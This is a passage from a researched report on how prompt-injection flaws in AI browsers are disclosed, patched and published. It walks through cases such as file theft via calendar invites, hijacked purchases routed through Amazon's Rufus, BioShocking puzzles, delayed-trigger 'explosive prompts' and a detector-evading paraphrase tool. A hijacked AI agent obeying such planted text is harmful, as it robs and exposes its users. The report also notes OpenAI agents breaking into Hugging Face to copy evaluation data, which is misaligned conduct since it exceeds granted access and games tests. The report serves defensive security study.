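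There appears to be no public case of a thief using a researcher's published text to rob the users of an AI browser. This is some evidence against very large thefts, since thousands of victims would probably have attracted attention, but weak evidence against small ones. If attackers had carried out 20 thefts with published texts, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being noticed, traced to the text and reported, the chance of no reports would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If each theft had a 50 per cent chance of being reported in this way, the chance of no reports would be about one in a million.

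The chance that a real attack would be discovered is unknown, but there are reasons to expect it to be low. A hijacked agent often completes the user's task too, as in the BrowseSafe++ tests, so the user may notice nothing. An attacker can also delete the malicious text afterwards. Bargury could recover the Cline issue because an independent archive had recorded it, but a deleted product review may leave no public copy.

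Attacks on ordinary software can also go unnoticed for years. Bilge and Dumitras identified 18 flaws that had been used in attacks before disclosure, 11 of which were not previously known to have been used this way. They found those attacks only because Symantec had kept records of downloaded files that they could search later. An AI browser vendor that keeps records of the pages its agent read and the actions it took could run a similar search after a proof of concept is published. Outsiders can't do this without the vendor's help. They could send agents with invented accounts to live websites and watch for anyone trying to use stolen account details, although this would reveal only attacks on the pages those agents visited.

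## How AI browser flaws are reported, fixed and made public

Coordinated disclosure comes from ordinary software, where an engineer can repair a flaw and then check that the repair works. It fits AI browsers less well, because developers can't confirm with a few tests that retraining a model has fixed a flaw.

### From private report to publication

The researcher first reports the flaw privately to the vendor. For an AI browser, the report should include the exact injection text, the page that carried it, the user's request, the product version, and how many runs succeeded and failed. The vendor then tries to reproduce the attack, which can fail even if the report is accurate, because the agent may behave differently on the next run or the vendor may have updated the model since. If the attack works, the vendor prepares a fix and the researcher tests the product again. The researcher publishes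 once the fix is out or an agreed deadline has passed.

The international standard for this process, ISO/IEC 29147, covers how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories. Its 2018 edition doesn't set a fixed number of days for repairs, but two influential organisations do. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between researchers and vendors, publishes flaws by default 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, or 7 if attackers are already using it. If the vendor releases a fix within the 90 days, the team normally waits 30 days after the release before publishing details. In July 2025, it began a trial of announcing the vendor and product within about a week of reporting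 a flaw, without technical details.

Project Zero's extra 30 days give people time to install the update. AI browser users need less time when the vendor updates its model or classifier centrally, but the delay would still be useful for testing whether the fix works.

In *From bugs to bypasses* (September 2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute considered how far these customs suit AI. They wrote about safeguards against misuse of a model, not prompt injection, but the two problems are similar because retraining may not fully solve either. They supported public programmes for reporting ways around safeguards, and advised vendors to define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before inviting reports, and make reports easy to track and reproduce.

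### Brave's report on Comet

On 25 July 2025, Chaikin and Sahib found that a Reddit comment could make Comet hand over a user's Perplexity account, and they reported it to Perplexity that day. Perplexity acknowledged the report and made a first fix on 27 July. Chaikin and Sahib retested Comet the next day, found that the fix was incomplete, and sent more details. On 11 August, they gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication, and on 13 August their last test before publication suggested that the flaw was gone. They published on 20 August, 26 days after the report. They then tested Comet again, found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and reported it again.

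Perplexity had responded quickly, and Brave had retested the product twice before publishing. The two researchers don't explain how the fix worked, how many times they ran the final test, or whether the later attack used the original text. They may have run too few tests to notice an attack that still worked occasionally. The fix may also have blocked the original text but not a variation, or Perplexity may have changed Comet after the final test.

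Suppose that retraining a learned defence cuts an attack's success rate to 10 per cent. A researcher who runs the attack 10 times still has a 35 per cent chance of seeing no successes and concluding that the vendor has fixed the flaw. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, the researcher would need about 300 runs without a success, and those runs would cover only one injection text.

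Vendors nevertheless describe fixes in the terms used for ordinary software. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that automated red teaming helped it "discover and patch" attacks on Atlas. Nolan (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that giving an agent wide latitude makes it easier for malicious content to influence it, "even when safeguards are in place". As Roesner and Kohlbrenner note, OpenAI has also accepted that prompt injection will remain a problem for models. A patched AI browser may therefore only be more resistant to known attacks than it was before. Researchers could make claims about patches more useful by publishing the retest date and the number of runs and different texts they tried.

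### A fixed boundary on local files

Perplexity repaired another Comet flaw more convincingly. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack that arrived in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, text far down in the description sent the agent to the attacker's website. The site led the agent to open a file on the user's computer and add its contents to a web address. Loading that address sent the contents to the attacker. In one version, Comet showed a warning only after it had sent the data.

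Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 22 October 2025. A month later, Bugcrowd, the platform handling the report, changed the flaw's severity to P1, the highest level. Perplexity acknowledged the flaw on 4 December and delivered a fix on 23 January 2026, 93 days after the report. On 27 January, the researchers confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but found that the agent could still reach the files through another form of address. They extended the deadline from 90 to 120 days. Perplexity issued a second patch on 11 February, and the researchers confirmed two days later that it worked. Zenity (2026) announced the flaw on 3 March, as part of a family of AI browser vulnerabilities it calls PleaseFix.

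Perplexity fixed the flaw with a rule in the browser's code that stops the agent, but not the user, from opening local files. The first version of the rule was incomplete, like the fix that Brave had tested. But a rule in code is easier to check, because a browser accepts a limited number of address forms and an engineer can test each one.

Perplexity also made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation before sensitive actions. Zenity Labs regards this as a weaker, "soft" boundary.

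Neither change prevents an attacker from hijacking the agent. A hijacked Comet that can't open local files may still be able to read the user's email or act on websites where the user is signed in. According to Zenity, the PleaseFix family also included credential theft through the password manager 1Password.

### BioShocking

The security company LayerX reported a technique it calls BioShocking to six vendors, and by its account only OpenAI fixed it. The technique uses a web page with a puzzle that rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once the AI agent has accepted the puzzle's rules, the last step sends it to a GitHub repository and asks it to copy the login details stored there. In a test with a controlled repository, all six agents copied the details: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome.

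LayerX reported its findings to Perplexity on 20 October 2025, to the makers of Atlas, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma on 30 October 2025, and to Anthropic on 26 January 2026. *BioShocking AI* (Underhill, 2026) listed only Atlas as "fixed" on 29 June 2026. Perplexity had closed or ignored the report, Anthropic's patch had failed, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma hadn't responded.

These labels are LayerX's own, and the vendors might describe events differently. LayerX doesn't report how often the attack succeeded, how it tested OpenAI's fix, or whether Anthropic's patch failed against the original page or a new version. The attack required the user to ask the agent to play a game on the attacker's page, which is less common than asking for a summary. That might justify giving the report a lower priority, but not ignoring it for eight months.

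LayerX recommends that the browser ask for the user's confirmation before it reads data from a signed-in account. If ordinary code enforced that rule, the agent would need confirmation before reading the repository, even if it still treated the task as a game. Teaching a model to reject this game is a weaker defence because an attacker can invent a different one.

### The Atlas attacks that OpenAI did not patch

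OpenAI's fix for BioShocking didn't protect Atlas against other techniques. *Grand Theft Atlas* describes two attacks that Zenity Labs reported to OpenAI on 11 January 2026. Both began with a comment under a post on X. When a user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, the comment led the agent to a site that presented the attacker's tasks as part of the sign-up. In the first attack, Atlas sent phishing messages to all the user's WhatsApp contacts. In the second, it filled an Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's.

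Atlas had several defences that depended on a model's judgement. Classifiers screened for malicious pages, injected instructions and unwanted visits to sensitive sites, and the agent's standing instructions required it to ask before sending a message. The researchers got past all of these by changing the wording and layout of their page.

They could not get past a rule in Atlas's code that stopped the agent from pressing Amazon's final purchase button. After a couple of days, they instead had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus did so because the request seemed to come from the customer. The rule didn't cover this other way of buying the goods. Perplexity's first rule on local files had a similar gap, which Perplexity could close within its own browser. OpenAI, however, has no control over which shopping assistants other companies add to their sites.

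OpenAI acknowledged the report on 17 February, more than five weeks after receiving it, and described the risks as "meaningful". Zenity Labs argues that no patch is possible because an AI browser's job is to read pages and act on them. This is true of the underlying weakness, but OpenAI could still have limited the damage. For example, code could require the user's approval before the agent changes a delivery address or messages a long list of contacts. The researchers themselves recommend such limits.

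The company presented the attacks at Black Hat, a security conference, in August, seven months after its report. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that the talk also covered Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet and Microsoft Edge. The Atlas flaws were still unpatched, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*. OpenAI retired Atlas the same month.

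### Seven browsers and the demand for a complete attack

Roesner and Kohlbrenner sent their findings on the same-origin policy to the makers of all seven products they tested, and received thoughtful replies from Brave, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete attack. The researchers' paper lists Perplexity among the vendors that had not replied, but according to a later University of Washington article, Perplexity declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox never responded. The project's web page lists Firefox both as declining and as not replying, but one of these entries is probably a mistake for Perplexity.

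OpenAI's objection is surprising because the researchers did carry out the theft on Atlas, and they call it a full proof of concept in their paper. They don't explain what OpenAI thought was missing. The objection would have been accurate for the other products. The researchers were studying how browsers are designed and assumed that some injection would eventually work, so they didn't try to develop a sophisticated one.

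In one test, Roesner and Kohlbrenner told each agent to do whatever the page instructed, so the user was already helping the attacker. Atlas obeyed, while Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini refused. The researchers also showed that Claude for Chrome could run a script inside an embedded frame from another site. This could be very dangerous if an attacker could trigger it, but the researchers requested the action themselves and had no injection that could do so.

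Vendors have good reasons to prefer reports that demonstrate a complete attack. A finished product combines several defences, so a classifier or a confirmation step might stop an attack that looks possible on paper. Vendors also have limited time and must decide which reports to investigate first.

A design flaw can be worth fixing before anyone has written an injection that exploits it. An engineer can confirm that an agent reads frames from other websites by asking it to summarise a page that contains one. The vendor can then decide whether the agent should have that access, and use injections from its own collection to test how easily an attacker could exploit it.

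The Atlas attacks show how much extra work a researcher must do to build a complete attack. Zenity Labs first confirmed, simply by asking, that Atlas would act in WhatsApp and Amazon. The team then had to make a stranger's comment trigger those actions. By the end, it had a convincing website, wording that worked and knowledge of the weak points in Atlas's defences, all of which would be valuable to a criminal. In the Comet research, Zenity Labs found it could keep revising an attack against its own test account until the attack worked reliably across many ordinary requests.

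The stronger demonstration got OpenAI to acknowledge the risk but didn't lead to a patch. A researcher who meets the demand for a complete attack therefore creates something more dangerous to store and share, with no guarantee that users will be safer.

### What bug bounties reward and protect

Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, can encourage the same escalation, because a researcher whose attack is too weak to qualify has a financial reason to strengthen it. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a programme for safety flaws that covers attacks in which a third party's text hijacks an agent, including a browser agent, and makes it leak private information or do something harmful. The attack must work at least half the time. If the same rule had applied to BrowserOS, Wang and colleagues' hand-written texts would not have qualified, with a success rate of 7 per cent, but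 those from their automated search would have, with 53 per cent.

Google's rules focus on what the attack achieves. In his December 2025 article on Chrome's defences, Parker announced rewards of up to $20,000 for breaches of the agent's security boundaries. Google's separate AI reward programme covers the theft of sensitive data and what Google calls rogue actions, such as changing something in a victim's account, but excludes jailbreaks. Microsoft's bounty for Copilot similarly excludes injections that affect only the tester. Microsoft's severity guide for AI flaws ranks an injection higher if it needs no action by the victim.

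Whether a flaw gets fixed can depend on how the vendor classifies the report, as Anthropic's handling of reports on its Chrome extension shows. SecurityWeek describes an attack by Zenity in which a user asks Claude to summarise recent emails and a hidden instruction in one of them gets the agent to run the attacker's script. The script could copy the inbox and share every file in the user's Google Drive. The attacker could also take over Slack and X accounts by having the agent pass on verification codes. Anthropic received the findings in December 2025 and January 2026 and classed them as "informative", a label that bounty programmes generally use for reports that don't require a fix. The flaws were still unpatched in August.

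A vendor may close a report without dismissing the flaw. The Hacker News (2026) describes two reports that the security firm Manifold sent to Anthropic on 21 May. The first showed that a forged click could trigger one of nine prompts that the extension accepts. Anthropic closed it because an earlier report, known as ClaudeBleed, already covered the underlying problem and was still awaiting a complete fix. The second concerned a setting in a web address that could let the extension act without asking. Anthropic classed it as informative, arguing that only the extension uses the setting, and only for tasks that the user has already told it to run unattended. Both problems were in the extension's code, so they occurred whether the user chose Opus, Sonnet or Fable, and a more resistant model would not have fixed them.

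Perplexity's decisions are also hard to predict from outside. It treated the theft of local files as critical, but closed or ignored the BioShocking report and declined the one from the University of Washington. It may have declined the latter because it lacked a complete attack, but that reason doesn't apply to BioShocking, which LayerX had demonstrated from start to finish on Comet.

Bounty rules also generally require testers to use their own accounts and to stop if they encounter somebody else's data. Zenity Labs tested Comet this way, using one Google account as the attacker and another as the victim, with invented passwords in the stolen file. OpenAI's disclosure policy also asks researchers to keep a flaw confidential until the company authorises publication, which it aims to do within 90 days of the report. A researcher could be left waiting if OpenAI neither fixes the flaw nor permits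 publication, so it makes sense to ask for a decision in writing.

OpenAI promises to treat research that follows its policy as authorised and not to take legal action over it. Microsoft and Anthropic make similar promises, known as safe harbour. Without them, a tester who bypasses a product's defences might be breaking computer misuse laws or the product's terms of service.

A safe harbour promise binds only the company that makes it, but an AI browser acts on websites owned by many others. The Atlas attacks used X, WhatsApp and Amazon. OpenAI could agree not to sue the researchers, but it couldn't permit them to send test messages through WhatsApp or place orders with Amazon. Testers can lower the risk by messaging only accounts they own, but they may still break another company's terms. Requiring testers to demonstrate a complete attack can therefore take them outside the protection the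 vendor can offer.

### One technique, several vendors

Disclosure is harder to arrange when one technique works on several products. Publishing as soon as the first vendor has a fix exposes users of the other products, but waiting for every vendor means that one that never replies can keep the flaw secret indefinitely. CERT/CC can help coordinate a common publication date, but it can't make the vendors finish their fixes by then.

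The time between report and publication has varied widely, as the table shows.

| Disclosure | Time from report to publication | State of the repair at publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chaikin and Sahib, Comet | 26 days | Seemed complete, but later testing showed that it wasn't |
| Roesner and Kohlbrenner, seven products | More than 60 days | No general solution; three vendors had replied constructively |
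| Zenity Labs, local files in Comet | 132 days | Fixed boundary in place and retested |
| LayerX, six products | About five to eight months | One product listed as fixed |
| Zenity Labs, Atlas | About seven months | Acknowledged but not patched |

A longer wait didn't reliably lead to a better fix. All six vendors in the BioShocking case had far more than Project Zero's 90 days, yet five products still had no working fix. Perplexity took more than three months to fix the local-file flaw, but that flaw had an identifiable cause that engineers could remove. The researchers could justify an extension because Perplexity was working on a specific gap.

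PleaseFix shows how publishing flaws in one product can affect another. When Zenity announced the Comet flaws on 3 March 2026, OpenAI had known about the Atlas attacks for 51 days and had not fixed them. Both sets of attacks used the same method, so anyone who read about Comet could try it on Atlas. The researchers call this method intent collision, and it makes the attacker's task look like a necessary part of the user's request.

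Publishing in March was defensible, because Perplexity had closed the route to local files and the published attack would probably have failed on Atlas without substantial changes. Zenity Labs found that Atlas immediately recognised the kind of simple page that had fooled Comet, so an attacker would have had to develop a more convincing one. Waiting for OpenAI to patch Atlas would also have kept Comet's users uninformed for at least another five months, since Atlas was still unpatched in August.

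Some researchers leave out the names of the affected browsers, as Trail of Bits did. This makes it harder for attackers to pick a target, but it also prevents users from finding out whether their own browser is vulnerable.

Giving every vendor the same deadline is simpler, provided it is counted from the day the last one receives the report. LayerX contacted Anthropic 88 days after OpenAI, so a 90-day deadline counted from the report to OpenAI would have left Anthropic two days. A fixed date also avoids a problem specific to learned defences, which a vendor can keep retraining against new variations for as long as the product exists. A researcher who agrees to wait until the vendor has finished may never be able to publish.

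## What researchers release, withhold or share on request

Once the vendor has fixed the flaw or the deadline has passed, a researcher is free to publish but still has to decide how much to release. The table compares eight forms of release.

| Form of release | What a defender can reproduce | What an attacker receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video | Nothing directly; it shows that the attack worked at least once | The attack goal, the route to it and a product worth trying |
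| Description of the technique | A new attack of the same kind, but not the original result | The idea, which may be enough if it is simple |
| Redacted text | The placement and formatting of the attack | A template with gaps to fill |
| Full text with a harmless goal | The original hijack, without the harm | Wording that works, ready for a new goal |
| Test code without attacks | The environment, the user's tasks and the scoring | The scoring step of an automated search |
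| Complete dataset | The published success rates; also material for training a detector | Every text, often with labels showing which ones worked |
| Gated release | Whatever is behind the gate, once approved | Nothing, unless an attacker gets approval or a recipient leaks it |
| Tool that generates or adapts attacks | Fresh attacks on the defender's own product after every update | Fresh attacks on any product the attacker can reach |

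Researchers often release some materials and restrict access to others. For example, *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) makes its test code, benchmark definitions and some prompt excerpts public. Only verified researchers will get the complete attack prompts, the collected injection texts and the attack program's stored strategies.

### Complete datasets

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) released nearly everything from their contest under an open licence, including the platform, details of the defences and all the submissions. The main phase had 370,724 submissions, and a second phase with stronger defences had 90,916. Together, these contained 208,095 distinct texts. Most levels had a harmless attack goal, which was to make the assistant send one agreed word to a fixed address. In the hardest level, the assistant had to send a profit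 forecast from an invented email.

This dataset's labels show whether each text made the assistant send the email and whether a defence caught it, so anyone can pick out the roughly 3,000 distinct texts that succeeded from start to finish. Defenders need those texts to test a new defence properly, but attackers can also use the labels to find them and skip about 205,000 failures.

Abdelnabi and colleagues released the data because earlier benchmarks contained only 100 to 1,000 attacks, mostly built from fixed templates, and developers could tune a defence to them. On existing benchmarks, fewer than 5 per cent of attacks had succeeded against Meta SecAlign, the model trained to ignore injections. When the researchers replayed attacks from the contest, 32 per cent succeeded. The model is now old, but the gap is consistent with Nasr and colleagues' warning about defences tested only on familiar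 attacks.

The attacks' harmless goal did little to prevent their reuse. Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted the email attacks to other tasks by changing the software around the model, paraphrasing the texts or both. The adapted attacks succeeded in 37 per cent of simplified coding tasks and 28 to 45 per cent of file-management tasks.

PICorpus, the collection that Damianakis and Psounis built for PIAtlas, contains 444,498 distinct attack instructions from twenty datasets, including LLMail-Inject. All twenty were already free to download under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and reuse the material, and PICorpus has the same licence. The researchers removed exact duplicates, put every record in one format and kept the success labels that contest organisers had published. They released no new attack texts, but they saved everyone, including attackers, the work of finding and sorting the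 existing ones.

When researchers collect injections from live sites, their data can also identify people and vulnerable projects. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) released about 15,300 injection texts found on real websites, but removed the web addresses and offers the full dataset only to people who pass vetting. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) released live attacks from GitHub unchanged except for usernames and login details, with a warning never to give them to an agent that can act. It argues that developers could not otherwise test their agents against real attacks. BrowseSafe++ also kept nearly all its injections word for word, but placed them in rewritten pages.

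Removing the addresses protects the websites' owners but gives defenders less information. A tester can still run the text through a detector but can't see where it appeared on the original page, and its placement may have been why it worked.

### Embargoes and gates

Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) withheld their data for *Defusing Explosive Prompts*. An "explosive prompt" is an injection text that stays inactive until a later event, such as the user thanking the agent. The researchers tried the technique on nine commercial agents, mostly coding tools, with 30 runs on each. It succeeded in 43 to 83 per cent of runs, depending on the product, while a plain instruction succeeded in at most 3 per cent.

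The researchers are withholding the dataset, the generator that produces the texts and the details of attacks on each product until every affected vendor has been notified and has had time to fix the problems. Vetted researchers can request the generator and a detector trained on its output.

The embargo protects less than it seems to, because the paper appeared in September 2026 before its authors had finished notifying the vendors. The paper explained the technique, gave short illustrations and named the nine products, so an attacker could learn the idea and which products it had worked on before some of the vendors had received a warning.

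Withholding the generator also makes defence harder, because a company without access has to build its own training data. Three existing detectors caught at most 52.7 per cent of explosive prompts when set to flag 1 per cent of harmless texts. Retraining detectors on the generator's output cut the attack success rate in a test environment from 34.3 per cent to about 8 per cent. The researchers' own detector cut it to 3.0 per cent, although they did not test it against an attacker who rephrases the condition to avoid detection.

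*Voluntary Servitude* (2026), a study of how attackers can use safety warnings to control agents, deals with this problem better. Its authors notified the providers of every model they had tested, the vendors of four browser agents and two makers of detectors. Each notice included a defence and started a 90-day embargo, which the authors extend if a fix is under way. The paper prints one example from each family of attacks and the full text of the defence, which is an instruction for the agent. The complete attack templates will be available only on request, after the embargo. Other developers can therefore try the defence immediately, but they can't test it against the full range of attacks without the templates.

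Access restrictions can also cover material that is already partly public. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) combines four sets of prompts that ask models to write harmful software. Its code will be public, but researchers will have to request the prompts through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Two of the four original sets have the MIT licence, so an attacker without approval can download those prompts elsewhere. The restriction mainly denies attackers the labels and the convenience of a single collection.

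### Tools that write attacks

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, released a tool that helps injection texts get past detectors. It uses a small language model to write four paraphrases of a text, scores them with the detector and keeps the one the detector rates least suspicious. In a test on 91 injections, this raised one detector's miss rate from 59 to 99 per cent and another's from 65 to 87 per cent.

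Rewriting also cut the rate at which the injections hijacked a small target model, from 38.5 per cent to 15.4 or 19.8 per cent, depending on which detector the rewritten versions had been selected to evade. For about one injection in six, the tool produced a version that both evaded the detector and hijacked the model.

Biswas calls the tool deliberately weak, since it uses one fixed prompt and four samples and has no access to the detector's internals. He argues that an attacker could rediscover the method with modest effort, which is persuasive because the method is just a paraphrasing prompt and a simple selection rule. But most of the weakness comes from settings that anyone can change. An attacker could ask for 400 paraphrases instead of four, or keep only those that also hijack the target, and Biswas acknowledges that a stronger search would do better.

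He didn't notify the detectors' makers before publishing, on the grounds that the detectors and datasets were public and the weaknesses were consistent with earlier research. Private notice would have helped less here than with an AI browser, because the makers can't update every copy people have downloaded. Notice might still have given them time to prepare a better version.

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) tests which defences stop which kinds of attack on a language-model application. Maiorano published 17 test prompts, a larger set of 60 templates with 300 paraphrases, and four small imitation applications to run them against. He withheld the engine that ran the main tests, citing intellectual property rather than safety.

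The missing engine hinders researchers and attackers only slightly. Maiorano says other researchers could repeat the paraphrasing experiment with a program of about 200 lines, and an attacker could write the same program. Writing the prompts for imitation applications does more to limit the harm, because he expects they would need changes to work against a real one.

### Proving possession with a hash

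A researcher who withholds an attack may want to prove later that they already had it. A cryptographic hash function makes this possible by turning a file of any length into a short string. The widely used SHA-256 produces a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and there is no known practical way to find another file that produces it.

A researcher can put the injection text, the date and a record of the test runs in a file, publish only the file's hash, and release the file itself when the embargo ends. Anyone can then hash the file and compare the result with the published hash. Changing even one space would change the hash, so a match shows that the file existed in exactly that form when the hash was published. The researcher has to publish the hash somewhere they can't backdate it, such as a public mailing list.

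An injection text may need more protection than a hash alone, because it can be short and predictable. The generator that Szczepaniak and colleagues built combines one each of 32 sentence patterns, 10 condition words, 24 triggers and 104 harmful requests, which gives 798,720 combinations, not counting optional opening phrases. If a researcher published only the hash of one of these texts, an attacker with the same parts could hash every combination on a laptop within seconds and find the match. The researcher can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, and revealing that string only with the file.

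Maiorano documented a hash commitment, though he used it to fix a test in advance. Before the first run, he recorded the 17 prompts and their hash in the project's version history. If he had later replaced a prompt to get a better result, the new set would not have matched the hash. His test program also checks the hash of each prompt before sending it. Since an author can rewrite a version history on their own computer, the record is convincing only if someone else holds a dated copy.

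The steps would be the same for a withheld discovery, which the prompts in that example were not. A matching hash wouldn't show that an attack works, that the researcher found it first or that they found it independently. The vendor or another tester would still have to run the attack to check that it works.

### When the material is already public

Researchers often defend a release by saying that attackers can already get the material. This is a good argument for releasing one more example of a known technique. Maiorano points out that his prompts come from techniques already described in academic papers and by OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of common software risks. Withholding 17 such prompts would do little to slow attackers.

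The argument that the material is already public is less convincing for a large collection, because sorting and labelling make the material easier to use. It is still fairly convincing for PICorpus, since an attacker could have downloaded the same twenty datasets. It is less convincing for attacks gathered from thousands of obscure pages, which few people would have found on their own.

*Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) applies the argument to a whole class of attack. The researchers tested staged injections against agents that carry out long tasks, and did not notify vendors because indirect prompt injection is already known and the weakness isn't specific to one product. They screened what they released, and admit that some risk of misuse remains. But almost every attack on an AI browser is an indirect prompt injection, so the class is a poor guide to how much a new attack would help a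 criminal. Explosive prompts, for example, belong to the same class, and they worked many times more often than the plain instruction in the same test.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) argues instead that its attacks are safe to publish because each one fits the tools and records of a single simulated environment and would need redesigning for a real one. This probably prevents simple copying but may not stop a determined attacker, since Abdelnabi and colleagues got a substantial share of their email attacks to work in coding and file-management tasks.

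The argument that material is already public is weakest for releasing an automatic attacker, because the texts the attacker will produce don't exist yet. A program that applies a known technique to a new target and improves it after each failure also gives people more than knowledge of the technique. Biswas's tool is simple enough that the argument still works, but it would be much harder to justify releasing a program like BrowseSafe-Adapt this way.

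### Can a model rebuild the attack from a description?

Many researchers describe a technique but leave out the injection text, assuming the description helps defenders more than attackers. That depends on how easily an attacker can write a working injection from the description, perhaps with a language model's help.

The most direct evidence comes from LLMail-Inject. Abdelnabi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 successful attacks from the second phase, ten at a time, and the model gradually built up a list of 12 families of techniques and a prompt for writing new attacks. The researchers used the list and prompt to generate 500 new texts, of which 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2.

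An attacker can generate texts almost for free, so even a 2 per cent success rate against GPT-5.2 is a risk. If each text had an independent 2 per cent chance of working, 35 attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. Against GPT-5.4-mini, where the rate was 18 per cent, four attempts would be enough.

This doesn't show that a short description in a blog post would work as well. The list and the prompt came from a model that had read many successful attacks, so they may have preserved details that a researcher would normally leave out. The main results also don't include a comparison with texts generated without the list. GPT-5.4 might have written some working attacks from the attack goal alone.

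Describing explosive prompts reveals most of the attack. The technique is to attach a condition to an instruction, and anyone who understands this can write an example in one sentence. The generator that Szczepaniak and colleagues withheld makes it faster to produce thousands of examples, but an attacker may need only one.

Other attacks depend more on their exact wording. One of the Comet exploits stopped working when the auditors corrected its spelling. Biswas also found that attacks a model had paraphrased from the original text hijacked the target about half as often as the originals. Attacks that a model wrote from only a description would probably work even less often.

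The evidence that models can rebuild exploits is stronger for ordinary software. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, gave three agent systems the crash diagnostics for 209 flaws in how programs handle memory. The systems produced working exploits for 161, 167 and 201 of them. But the flaws were already public, so the models may have seen the exploits or the fixes during training. Crash diagnostics are also much more precise than a description of a prompt injection, and an agent can check repeatedly whether its exploit crashes the program.

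The assumption therefore looks wrong for simple techniques and unproven for attacks that need careful wording. To test it, researchers could give a model a one-sentence summary of an attack, a detailed description or a redacted text in separate trials, and compare how many attempts it needs to produce a working attack. They could also run trials with only the attack's goal, to check whether the descriptions help at all.

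How much withholding an attack's text hinders defenders also depends on how easily a model can rebuild the attack. If rebuilding is easy, withholding the text gives little protection, but a vendor can rebuild the attack too. Withholding matters most when rebuilding is difficult, because it then slows down both attackers and defenders. In either case, the vendor of the flawed product needs the original text, because the failure of a different text doesn't show that the original would also fail.

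### The case against withholding

Results that nobody can reproduce may be wrong, and a scoring mistake can change them completely. Maiorano reports that an early measurement of his own suggested that two of his imitation applications blocked at least 98 per cent of attacks. In fact, they were rejecting most requests, whatever the content, because the test program sent requests too quickly. When he slowed the program down, one application blocked none of the attacks and the other blocked 10 per cent of the originals and 2 per cent of the paraphrases. Maiorano found the mistake himself, but an outsider with only the first percentages could not have done so.

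Even correct scores depend heavily on details that a short summary omits. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), who studied jailbreaks rather than prompt injections in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, found that the measured success rate changed with the model that helped write the attacks. It also changed when they gave the automated judge different information and scored the same outputs again. They therefore released the outputs, settings and scores behind their results, along with 445,752 jailbreak prompts. Publishing only the outputs and scores would let readers check the scoring, but not whether the attacks were good.

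Partial releases can mislead people too. Abdelnabi and colleagues say that the organisers of one other injection contest released no data, and those of another released only what they called the "lower quality" attacks. Keeping the best attacks private is a reasonable precaution, but a defence tested only on the rest will score better than it deserves, and buyers may not know that the best attacks were missing.

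Restricting access hurts small teams most. A large AI company can hire its own attackers or pay a security firm, while a small browser company may depend on published tests. Access rules that favour recognised researchers could exclude the smaller company. The *Prompt Bank*, for instance, is for "bona fide researchers" working on topics such as model refusals and interpretability, or on "related defensive applications". A browser company's security staff might qualify, depending on how the people who grant access interpret those words.

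Withholding proofs of concept also makes vendors' claims harder to check. Vendors already withhold the attacks they use in internal tests, and if independent researchers do the same, buyers have to compare claims they cannot test.

### Independent testers and hidden tests

People who favour withholding attacks argue that the public doesn't need them if somebody trustworthy can run them. An independent tester could run the same private attacks against every product and publish the scores, which would help buyers more than injection texts they don't have the staff to use.

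Testers find it harder to stay independent when the vendor pays for the test or controls what they may publish. The public had to wait ten months to read about the audit that Perplexity commissioned from Trail of Bits. A tester with its own funding and a fixed publication date would be more useful to buyers, as long as vendors gave it enough access.

A hidden test set also prevents developers from training on the test, deliberately or by accident. Heldt and colleagues built theirs around software flaws without public exploits or fixes, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched. They published the scores but kept the test inputs and detailed scoring rules private.

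Readers then have to trust that Heldt and colleagues scored each exploit fairly and that the flaws were absent from everything the models had seen. A second team with access to the private material could check both without making the material public.

Hidden tests for AI browsers can also weaken with reuse, because the vendor may receive the injection texts during the first test and train its model on them before the second. The tester would need to replace texts regularly, which would make scores from different years harder to compare. If the tester published a hash of each test set beforehand and released the set after retiring it, outsiders could at least confirm which attacks the tester had used.

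### Whether gates hold

There is little public evidence on how well access gates work. A useful record would include how many people applied, how many the gatekeepers refused and whether any restricted text later appeared elsewhere. No such record seems to exist for injection texts.

Private data can become public even when nobody with permission leaks it. According to Heldt and colleagues, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. The researchers' account doesn't suggest that the data included injection texts. But the agents were looking for solutions to a test, so a private collection of test material can attract an attack.

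An approved recipient could also leak the material, and no one can recall it after people have copied it. If each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, by accident or on purpose, the chance of at least one leak is about 39 per cent with 50 recipients and about 87 per cent with 200. The true risk per person is unknown, but approving enough people to satisfy small teams also makes a leak more likely.

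Restricting access to a proof of concept can be useful even if it eventually leaks, provided vendors fix the flaw first. In Mitra and Ransbotham's study, full disclosure of software flaws led to earlier attacks, so a delay of a few months could prevent real harm. But if a learned defence never fully stops the technique, restricting access only postpones the risk, and defenders without access can't use the proof of concept for testing.
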